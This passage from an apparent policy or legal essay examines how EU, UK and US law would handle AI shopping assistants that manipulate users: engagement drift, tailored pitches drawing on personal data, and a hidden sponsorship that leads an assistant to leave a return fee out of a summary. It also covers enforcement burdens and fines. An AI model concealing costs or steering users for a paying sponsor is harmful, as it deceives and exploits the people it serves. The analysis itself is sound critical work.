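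Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of a typical US company already owe a duty to its shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when this reduces profits, so a legal duty to users would come first. This is a good answer to the legal conflict, but the financial incentive would remain, and a company would probably interpret its duty to users as narrowly as possible. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which lets their directors consider other people's interests alongside shareholders' profits, but users generally can't sue to make them do so.

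Khan and Pozen also worried that the duty would make companies that depend on surveillance look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as restricting those companies' business models. Whether they are right depends on how strictly courts would apply the duty. Their criticism would be fair if a provider could satisfy it with a paragraph in its terms of service.

### What current law leaves open

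Engagement drift is the least regulated of the three cases. Unless it causes serious harm or leads the assistant to mislead people, an authority would struggle to find a clear rule against it. The law on the tailored pitch is partly unsettled. In the EU, its legality depends mostly on whether the shopper gave valid consent, while in the US a truthful pitch is probably legal in most cases. The hidden sponsorship is already illegal under consumer law in the EU, the UK and the US, but someone has to discover it before the law can be enforced.

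The laws also require different kinds of proof:

| Law | What an authority has to show | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A banned technique, a distorted decision and likely significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| GDPR | Unlawful use of personal data | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU unfair practices law | An unfair practice likely to change a consumer's decision, or one on the blacklist | In large cross-border cases, at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
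| US FTC Act | Deception about something important, or unfairness with substantial injury | Usually none for a first violation |

An authority would need evidence of the payment for the hidden sponsorship and of its effect on the summary. A contract might prove the payment, but the provider could say that the assistant left out the return fee by mistake. An audit that turns the advertising campaign on and off could show that the payment affected the summary, but a single shopper can't run one.

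A legal case over the tailored pitch would require evidence of how the provider used her data. In the EU, she can request a copy of that data, but a list of visited pages and clicks wouldn't show why the assistant mentioned owners' comments first. Engagement drift may leave even less evidence, because there may be no payment and no email in which an employee proposed manipulating anyone. An investigator would need the provider's training records.

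Data protection authorities and the FTC can demand internal documents, but they first need a reason to investigate, and the documents have to exist. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, which normally don't include shopping assistants. A provider may therefore have no record of why its assistant left out a return fee.
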